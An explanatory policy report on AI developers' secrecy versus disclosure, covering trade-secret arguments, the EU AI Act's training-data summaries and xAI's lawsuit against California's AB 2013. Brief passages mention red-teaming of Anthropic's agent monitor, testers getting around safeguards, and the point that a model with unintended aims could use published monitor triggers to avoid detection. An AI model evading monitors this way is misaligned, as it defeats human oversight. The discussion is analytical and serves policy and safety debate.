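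No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. The November paper *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. Other evidence suggests that large gaps remain. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were all closed, meaning outsiders could not download them, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The next four were open, but developers can still keep secret how they made an open model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

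In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised more openness. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) replied that they could start immediately by publishing how much computation they used to train each model.

### Competitive reasons and security reasons

The index also recorded the reasons companies gave for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions identically, saying that it was protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It said that details of its training data would help people poison the data by planting harmful material where a developer will collect it. It withheld the total cost of its model as confidential business information. It argued that exact figures for computation, combined with the model's design and a summary of its data, could reveal its approach to competitors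 and help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

Competition justifies secrecy only until rivals have the information, and it doesn't justify withholding that information from an independent tester who promises not to pass it on. Security concerns may justify secrecy even after rivals have the information, and they apply to anyone who might leak it. When a developer gives both reasons, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, it is hard to tell when the secrecy should end or who should be exempt from it.

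Google's argument about computation is mainly about competition, since someone who wants to misuse a model gains little from knowing how many calculations went into training it. The argument also concerns a combination of facts, so it is a better reason for withholding the model's design than for withholding a single total, and Ritchie asks Google to disclose only the total.

Companies can also describe their security without compromising it. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed in general terms how they protect their models from theft. Some secrecy about training data may instead be a response to copyright lawsuits, which Wan and colleagues think discourage developers from revealing what they copied.

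### What developers know and outsiders don't

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into a hospital's computer systems. The hospital is not a customer, but it could be harmed if someone steals the model or if the developer sells it without good safeguards. Some of the developer's information about the model would help the hospital judge that risk, and some would mainly help a rival or a criminal.

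| Information | Could it be a trade secret? | How much does it bear on outsiders' risk? | Would publication be an information hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which make it work) | Yes. They are costly to produce, and a rival could run the model with them | Moderately. Experts can study the model more closely, but most people learn nothing from the numbers | Yes, for a dangerous model. Anyone could run it and remove its safeguards |
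| Training methods, including computing power | Yes, unless rivals can readily work them out | Usually little, except for methods meant to make the model safe | Sometimes. They could help others build an equally dangerous model |
| Training data | The selection and mixture could be, but not a public web page in it | Moderately. The data affect privacy, bias and what dangerous knowledge the model has | Sometimes. Exact sources could help people to poison the data |
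| Evaluation methods (how the developer tests the model) | Yes, if the tests are costly to design and rivals lack them | Greatly. Outsiders can't judge a result without knowing how the developer got it | Sometimes. Questions about making weapons could teach a reader something |
| Evaluation results | Weak claim for a released model that rivals can test themselves, stronger before release | Very greatly | Rarely for a score, but often for a working attack |
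| Incidents | Occasionally, if they contain costly lessons about what fails | Very greatly | Until someone fixes the flaw |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Yes, until release, because they reveal a company's plans | Greatly, if the developer already uses the model or someone could steal it | Sometimes. They could attract thieves or push rivals to hurry |

The hospital needs to know that the model can break into systems like its own, how the developer tested this, and whether the safeguards held. It mostly does not need the weights and training methods, which are the strongest trade secrets here. Publishing the facts the hospital needs would put the developer at some disadvantage, since a rival would learn what is possible and might aim for the same ability, but it would not show the rival how to build the model.

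Developers have the least justification for keeping incidents secret. If an AI agent has broken into one hospital, other hospitals need to know, and the developer's embarrassment doesn't count as a competitive loss. The developer may have to withhold the technical details until the software's makers have fixed the flaw that the agent exploited.

Training data, more than the other categories, combines trade secrets with information that outsiders have good reason to want. A full list of sources would let a rival see how the developer chose its material, while the hospital might only want to know whether the model was trained on stolen patient records. New laws in Europe and California require summaries of training data, not full lists.

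### How far the comparison with chemicals and drugs holds

Once a doctor knows which chemical a solvent contains, she can look up decades of studies on it. Because the chemical is the same in every drum, those studies apply to all of them. An AI model's name doesn't lead to a comparable body of research, because the model is new and its developer may have run most of the tests. Publishing the model's weights would identify it exactly, but it would also give everyone the model itself, which is more like distributing a chemical than naming it.

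A drug trial has a fixed protocol, and its sponsor must register what it will measure before seeing the results. An AI evaluation is easier to change. The same model may fail a hacking test with one attempt but pass with better tools and a hundred attempts. A developer could choose the version of the test with the most favorable result, much as drug companies once chose which outcomes to publish. It could avoid some suspicion of doing this by recording the exact model, tools and number of attempts.

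Results also go out of date quickly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that companies use for their own research, sometimes before anyone outside can use them. Companies may retrain and modify these models continuously, so there is no obvious time to report on them. Some standard tests may also be becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report after every significant change and at least every 90 days.

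Companies also don't agree on what to measure. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published "speedometer-like" data about their models for the first time, but they used different units and thresholds for slowing down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). The different units make the two companies' figures hard to compare.

These differences make disclosure harder to design, but they don't all favour secrecy. A result that is out of date in a few months has also lost most of its commercial value by then. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Mozilla. Rivals can match an ability without knowing the method behind it, so the gap is a poor guide to how long methods stay valuable. But it suggests that a competitive reason for hiding what a model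 can do should expire within months, rather than after the ten years that US chemical law allows.

Drug and pesticide makers' best argument for secrecy is that rivals could use published studies to win approval for their own products. That argument is also weaker for AI, because a safety test of one company's model doesn't show that another company's model is safe. A rival therefore couldn't avoid much testing by filing the results. It could copy the testing method, but outsiders would usually benefit if more companies used good tests.

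Fracking in Pennsylvania is a closer parallel, because rivals could see both a well's recipe and its output. AI developers already advertise their models' scores, so a rival who also saw the training methods could tell which methods worked. That is a good reason to keep detailed methods secret when the results are public.

### Could disclosure make rivals speed up?

Disclosure could also add to the danger. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power towards its own research, competitors may feel pressure to speed up their own. They might then spend less time on safety tests. By contrast, when a drug company publishes a failed trial, its competitors usually have a reason to be more careful.

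The public would bear much of the harm, so this objection doesn't depend on the developer's right to its secrets. The four questions set out earlier about risk and competitive loss don't fully address it, since they treat competition mainly as a loss to the company. But secrecy may not prevent a race either, because competitors hear rumours, hire one another's staff and may overestimate a rival they can't see.

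Developers also publish such figures when it suits them. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed that its staff were about four times as productive with an unreleased model called Mythos Preview. A company that volunteers this can't easily argue that a rough figure for computing power would be too provocative. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish broad summaries and give exact figures to regulators or to testers bound by confidentiality agreements.

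They would prioritise four disclosures about internal models: how their abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply, what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the work on training new models a human expert reviews. None of these requires publishing a training recipe. The hospital would learn from these disclosures that a model with new hacking abilities exists and who is monitoring it.

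A developer could still leave things out. Researchers checked factories' pollution reports against air monitors beyond the fence, but outsiders can't test a model that exists only on a company's own computers unless the company gives them access. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of risk. As with chemicals, a duty to publish might also discourage developers from looking for problems, a risk Charnock and colleagues note. The law should therefore require testing as well as publication.

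### Does secrecy make AI safer?

Computer security experts have argued about this for much longer than AI developers have. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, held that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this principle to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a design slows attackers, who must first work out what they are attacking, but argue that relying on secrecy is a mistake. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that thinks nobody can see the flaw has less reason to fix it.

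Openness also lets more people look for flaws, and other developers can learn from the ones they find. Outside scrutiny has already helped AI companies. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards.

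However, these testers had private access, and the companies didn't have to publish their safeguards first. The examples are good evidence for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for full publication. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code is safer only if people study it and developers promptly fix its flaws.

The case against openness is stronger for AI than for most software. A company can send out a fix for a faulty program, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and some of those people may train the model to ignore its safeguards. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't support publishing such weights, because it applies to systems whose design is of little use to an enemy who steals it, and anyone who copies the weights has the model's dangerous abilities.

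Descriptions of safeguards can be hazardous too. If a developer publishes exactly which words trigger its monitor, a criminal can avoid them. Charnock and colleagues add that a model with aims its developer didn't intend might use the same information to avoid detection, a problem that chemicals don't pose. They distinguish such details from general methods for training a model to behave well, which seldom reveal a specific weakness.

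Most security researchers favour telling a software maker about a flaw first and the public later, after there has been time to fix it. That approach suits the hospital's case, because the AI developer can privately tell the makers of the hospital's software which flaws its model exploited and still publish the model's overall result straight away. The result might tempt a criminal to steal the model, but it wouldn't show how to break into the hospital's systems. The hospital could use the result to decide how urgently to update them.

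## 2024 to 2026: the EU's public training-data summaries and the trade-secret objections

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, a wide-ranging law that entered into force in August 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish summaries of the models' training data. These summaries are of little use to a hospital worried about hackers, but the hospital might consult them to find out whether a model was trained on stolen patient records, and a novelist might check whether it was trained on her books. Before the law took effect, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

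### How much detail is sufficient?

The Article requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" that follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to Recital 107, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. Under the same recital, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets and confidential business information.

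A training-data summary can be comprehensive and still be of little use to a novelist. "Books, news sites and computer code" covers a lot of material, but she has a claim only over her own books, so she needs to know about individual works, or at least the collections that contain them. The more precisely a developer describes those collections, the more a rival learns about which material it thought worth having. The AI Act doesn't specify how much detail is sufficient, so the Commission had to decide when it wrote the template.

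A consultation drew more than 430 responses. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, a law firm's commentary, described the preliminary version of the template as setting up a battleground between developers and copyright holders. The European Commission published the final version, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect for new models. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

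### What developers must publish about each source

The template covers every stage of training, but not documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. The detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download free | Name of each large dataset, with a link if there is one; a general description of the others | Names of the smaller datasets |
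| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, video or audio | Who granted the licences, and for which works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Websites it scraped | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and all individual pages |
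| Its own users' data | Which products or services the data came from, and the type of data | How much it used |
| Text or images made by other AI models | Names of those models if they are on the market; information about any others | Exact amounts |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that a developer uses. A developer whose public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) has to name any dataset with more than 300 billion. It could leave out the name of a collection of medical papers with 50 billion tokens, roughly as much text as half a million novels.

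If the developer also scrapes 20 million domains, it must list the 10% that supplied the most content, or 2 million domains. A few large sites usually supply much of the text, so the list would probably account for most of the data but leave out the other 18 million domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions from owners of unlisted sites. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the 10% rule was unclear.

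Developers report the total size of their training data in one of three bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest total in the middle band is ten thousand times the smallest, so readers learn very little about the size of a dataset in that band.

### What the Commission chose to protect

The Commission gave the firmest protection to the data mix, the proportion of each kind of material used in training. If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which 40% are ordinary web pages, 30% computer code, 20% scientific papers and 10% books, the developer has to tick the box for more than 10 trillion tokens and describe the types of text, but it can keep all four percentages secret.

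Leaving out the percentages is reasonable, because a rival could copy them at once and the novelist would gain almost nothing from them. Researchers looking for bias would learn more from them than she would, but the template does ask developers to describe the languages in the data.

The treatment of licensed data is less well justified. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the licences because they are parties to them. This holds for a publisher that signed a licence, but not for a novelist whose publisher licensed her books without telling her.

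The rule for other private datasets is even harder to defend. A developer must name one only if it is already publicly known, so the best-hidden datasets get the most protection. If a data broker had sold the developer a hospital's records, the summary might mention only English text that includes personal data, and no hospital could tell whether its records had been used.

The Commission made these choices once, for all developers. Companies therefore don't have to file justifications for secrecy that officials must then review, which avoids a backlog like the one at EPA. But the template also protects information that a particular company would lose nothing by publishing, and the protection never expires, so a developer can still withhold the training-data mix of a model it withdrew years ago.

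### The objections from both sides

Developers defend secrecy largely with the reasons that Anthropic and Google gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index: competitive advantage and the risk of data poisoning. The competitive argument has some force against publishing the domain list. A company that found a large, overlooked archive of engineering manuals might have to reveal it, and competitors could then scrape it too. The poisoning argument is weaker here, because the list covers the largest sources and an attacker could guess many of them.

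Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own template, argues in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful trade secrets, because the leading developers all train on nearly the same public material. It expects their domain lists to look almost identical. If so, publishing the lists would do developers little competitive harm, though it would make the extent of their copying obvious. But nobody can test this prediction until developers publish the lists. Two companies can also give the same websites very different weights, and the template lets them keep those weights secret.

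Critics also complain that the template requires too little. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission settled for broad ranges when it could have required exact sizes and composition. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

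In March 2026 the European Parliament declared existing law insufficient to deal with AI and copyright. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission defended its template but promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need. It then asked AI companies and copyright holders for their views in a consultation that closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

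On the same day, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave an opinion that illustrates the difficulties rightsholders face. The press publisher Like Company had sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also concluded, on separate legal grounds, that training is not an online use of a press publication, so that part of the case might have failed even with better evidence. A training-data summary would not necessarily have supplied that evidence, since a publisher's site appears on the list only if it is among the top 10%.

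### Does trade secret law justify thin summaries?

Margoni and King (2026) argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that trade secret law protects developers less than they might think. Courts tend to reject claims that don't identify the secret precisely, and a vast collection of public web pages, such as Common Crawl, which anyone can download, will rarely meet the definition of a trade secret in the EU Trade Secrets Directive.

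A developer's instructions for choosing pages and a specialised collection, such as expert-labelled medical images, could both qualify as trade secrets. But developers report in the template which data they used, not how they chose them. Margoni and King doubt that a rival could infer the instructions from the sources, because many different filters would produce a similar collection.

The Directive limits the protection of even a genuine trade secret. It makes exceptions for whistle-blowing and legitimate interests, lets workers disclose a secret to their representatives, and makes disclosure lawful whenever EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary, so a company can't use the Directive as a reason to publish none. The Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, restricts what officials may do with information they receive.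 Margoni and King interpret it as leaving the developer's duty to publish in place.

This reading is convincing when a company leaves a required field blank, but it helps less when a company fully completes a form that requires little. The Directive's exceptions mainly protect people who disclose a secret and don't by themselves oblige a company to reveal one. That obligation has to come from the AI Act, and the Commission has already decided how much disclosure the Act requires.

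Margoni and King would therefore have an authority or court decide what can stay secret. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which a credit-scoring company cited trade secrets when someone asked how it had used their personal data. The Court of Justice held that the company must at least show the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. It also held that national law may not automatically favour the trade secret.

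Under their proposal, a developer would have to justify each trade-secret claim to the AI Office, which would give a reasoned decision that the courts could review. The public would see the names of the major datasets and a fuller domain list, and the AI Office would receive the exact composition of proprietary datasets in confidence. The European Medicines Agency handles redactions in clinical reports in much the same way.

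The precedent is imperfect because that case concerned a person's legal right to information about herself, whereas a training-data summary is for everyone. The proposal would also need many more officials, and Margoni and King themselves warn that a shortage of administrative capacity could become the bottleneck.

### What companies published

For months the leading developers published very little. OpenAI described the training data for GPT-5, released in August 2025, in a single sentence that mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Open Future pointed out that Google and Mistral, a French developer, gave similarly brief accounts of their models. All three companies had signed a voluntary code of practice in which they accepted the duty to publish summaries.

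Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, could find only five training-data summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. They built a scoring system with 242 metrics, of which 46 concern scraped data and only 14 concern user data. It gives one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand the summary). Outsiders can check clarity by reading the summary, but they mostly can't check correctness because only the developer has the data.

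OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published summaries in March 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept counting the summaries. The August figures below come from its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

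| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to need a summary but had none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

By December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. It gave 27 of those a D+ or lower for usefulness, including all six of OpenAI's and all eight of Anthropic's. Smaller developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France got the best grades, so the paperwork is manageable even for organisations with far less money. But several of these developers run open projects and had already chosen to share their data, so they had less to lose by publishing a summary.

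The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, which the AI Office may not share. A missing summary doesn't necessarily mean that a company is secretive. The lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM had the highest score in the 2025 Transparency Index.

### Looking for Reddit in Anthropic's summary

Reddit, a discussion site, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train its Claude models. Suppose a Reddit user tries to find out whether Claude was trained on her comments by reading the training-data summaries that AI Accountability Lab reviewed in August 2026.

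She first has to find the right document. The lab came across Anthropic's summaries almost by accident, on a separate page. There she can at least choose the model she wants, because Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family. Google published one document for a group of models, even where it had trained them differently.

Next she looks for Reddit on the list of domains. The site is so large that it would almost certainly be in the top 10% if Anthropic had scraped it. But the lab found no information about scraped domains in the summary, so she can't infer anything from Reddit's absence. The lab found that no other developer had listed the websites it crawled either.

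She then checks the dates. The template asks for the months when scraping began and ended. The lab criticises Anthropic for wording such as "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves open whether other data was collected later. If Anthropic had licensed the comments from Reddit, it would only have had to tick "yes" and "text" on the form.

The user has learned almost nothing about her comments, and the missing answers have a weak claim to being trade secrets. Everyone in the industry knows that Reddit contains a great deal of conversation. Confirming that Anthropic had used it would not show a rival how Anthropic filtered the comments or how much weight it gave them. The confirmation could matter a good deal in a lawsuit, but avoiding lawsuits is not a competitive reason for secrecy.

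### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, companies had to publish the summaries, but the AI Office couldn't enforce the requirement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly, not whether a particular book was in the training data. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

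On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal demands, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the demands went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions about copyright went to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to reply. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as preliminary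 to any formal investigation. The Commission did not name the recipients.

By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or formal finding about any training-data summary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The best-known follow-up concerned safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

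Still, the number of summaries the lab had found doubled between August and December. In August it knew of only one Chinese developer with a summary, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published theirs too. The requests may have prompted some of the increase, but companies also released new models in those months and the lab kept searching.

### How much do the summaries tell outsiders about safety?

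The template is mainly about copyright and privacy. The Commission hopes that the summaries will also help researchers study the risks and harms associated with the data, but few of the answers would help them assess a model's dangerous abilities. A biosecurity expert, for example, would want to know whether the training data included detailed papers on engineering viruses and whether the developer had removed them. The template covers the removal of illegal content, such as child abuse images or terrorist material. Scientific papers on viruses are usually legal, so a developer that filtered them out could publish the same summary as one that kept them all.

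Developers can also answer the question about illegal content without giving useful information. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for its Grok model mentioned no measures to remove child abuse material from the training data. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular filtering method, so readers can't tell whether it did.

A few other answers help indirectly. The summary must give the latest date when the developer collected data. If a safety test's questions were published after that date, the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers in training, so a good result is stronger evidence of safety. Developers must also name any model on the market whose output they trained on. If researchers later find a serious flaw in that model, they know which other models to check for it.

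Most of the safety information goes to the AI Office in private. In August, developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model after release. Some of those answers would be an information hazard if the Commission published them in full. But a developer could say publicly whether it removed papers on engineering viruses from its training data without naming the papers or revealing how it built its model. The Commission can revise the template, and adding that question would do little harm to developers' competitive position.

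## 2024 to 2026: California's training-data law and the xAI lawsuit

California also makes developers publish summaries of their training data, under Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Developers must say whether they cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why, which might help the biosecurity expert. But the law has no exemption for trade secrets, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing it.

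### What AB 2013 requires

The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that offers Californians a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, must post a "high-level summary" of the data it used to develop the system. The summary must cover twelve topics:

| Subject | Topics |
|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; whether it used synthetic data, which computers generate |
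| Contents | The number of data points, which can be a range; their types; whether they include copyrighted or similarly protected material; whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
| Use | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data; when it first used them |

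The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including those that hardly anyone still uses. It exempts systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defence, but not small companies, free products or open models. It sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

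The EU's template specifies which sources developers must name, but California's law leaves them to work out what a high-level summary is. The law's phrase "the sources or owners of the datasets" could mean a list of two million domains or just the words "public websites".

### What the companies posted

OpenAI's answer is closer to the second. Its summary covers all its systems together and sorts their data into public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to Popular AI. OpenAI also says its data collection began around 2018.

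xAI posted its own summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI called the summary a precaution that revealed no trade secrets, and said that California might still demand more. Anthropic has also posted a summary. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for information as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries to be a trade secret.

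The novelist couldn't tell from OpenAI's or xAI's broad groups whether either company had trained on her books. The biosecurity expert needs to know exactly what a developer's cleaning removed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't check this without transparency. That is a good reason to ask about cleaning, but a developer might answer that it filtered its data "for quality and safety", which would tell the expert almost nothing.

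### xAI's four objections

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It gives legal data as an example. Many developers collect rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that also looks in less obvious places may build a better legal model. If it names those places, rivals can collect the same material. Knowing a dataset's size helps rivals work out how much they lack, and the cleaning method shows them which material xAI thinks is worth keeping.

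xAI's boldest claim is that publication would be an outright taking, for which California must pay whatever the law's purpose. It relies on a 2021 Supreme Court decision, about union organisers' access to farms, which held that a government takes property when it appropriates the owner's right to keep others out. A trade secret consists of little else, so on this view a government that publishes one always takes it. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets, although one judge in the tobacco case reasoned in a similar way.

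xAI's fallback argument is that the law fails the *Penn Central* test. The company began developing models in early 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced, and says it had no reason to expect the law. That claim is stronger for the earlier models. Grok 1 came out in November 2023, two months before the bill's introduction, and Grok 2 in August 2024, while legislators were considering it. But Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out in 2025, after the governor had signed the law. If xAI gathered new data for them after the signing, it could have foreseen that it would have to describe those data.

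xAI also objects that the law compels it to speak. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, even about facts, and xAI argues that California is favouring some viewpoints by exempting security and defence systems. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds this argument weak, because such exemptions don't obviously favour anyone's opinions.

Finally, xAI calls the law too vague. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. This complaint is in tension with the takings claims. If 100 words are enough, xAI can probably comply without revealing anything valuable. xAI says it doesn't know whether the law requires far more detail than that, but only then would it lose its secrets.

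### Why the judge found the secrets too abstract

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. He let xAI sue before California had taken any action against it, because the state would not rule out taking action. But he held that xAI had not shown that it would probably win, which it had to do to get the injunction.

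Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the problem was that xAI had not identified any of its own. Federal courts in California require a company to describe a trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. xAI had mostly described what AI developers do in general. It conceded that many of them use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

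A company can describe a secret in a lawsuit without giving it away, because courts can keep evidence confidential. xAI itself cited orders that protected AI training data in other cases, and it could have described one unusual source to the judge in private. Bernal asked for much the same thing as EPA asks of a plant that wants to hide a chemical's name, and xAI can still provide it as the case goes on.

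### Three tests for compelled speech

The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) set out the three tests a court could apply.

| Test | What the state must show | Who supports it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass | xAI |
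| *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass | California and its supporters on appeal |

In the Ninth Circuit, a law that requires a company to speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. Bernal held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because the summaries help people compare AI products. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to eliminate biased data, but the phrase it quoted came from a labour group that supported the bill, and the law doesn't require developers to disclose anything about bias.

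Bernal then chose between the two more lenient tests. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court has seldom used that test except for misleading advertisements, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He thought at least some consumers could probably learn something useful from the summaries. He left the question of whether California was asking for more than it needed until there was more evidence, but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it.

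He was less impressed by the complaint about vagueness, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

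xAI argues that the summaries can't be commercial speech because it has no commercial motive to publish them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit group supporting California, replies that a food company has no commercial motive to tell customers about saturated fat either, yet courts treat such labels as commercial speech. This is a good answer, because if a company's reluctance were enough, it could escape the lenient tests for the very facts it most wanted to hide. The group adds that xAI compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data were secret.

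xAI has a more useful precedent in a 2024 case brought by X Corp., the social media company. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made such companies report on how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other categories, because the reports would have revealed their opinions on politically charged subjects. AB 2013 asks for much plainer facts, and developers can describe them in their own words. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also urged a relaxed test for laws that require accurate commercial information.

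The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his own court, and AB 2013 remains in force.

### Would the summaries help rivals?

In its September reply to California, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible, because a rival that learned of one overlooked archive could collect it without seeing the rest of the list, and might be able to judge from the model's published test scores how useful the archive was.

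But a summary like OpenAI's would not name the archive. Competitors have already published comparable summaries, and xAI has published one that it says gives nothing away. This suggests that such summaries do developers little harm. It doesn't show that a detailed list would be harmless, since the companies chose how much to reveal. The state's lawyers say that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions. If the courts hold California to that, complying will do xAI little harm, but outsiders won't learn much about its training data.

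xAI doubts that the public needs the information at all. It says that consumers care about how a model performs and that test reports tell them more than a list of datasets. This is probably true of most users. As Hattingh points out, however, researchers can use information about training data to judge whether those test results are reliable and whether someone may have poisoned the data.

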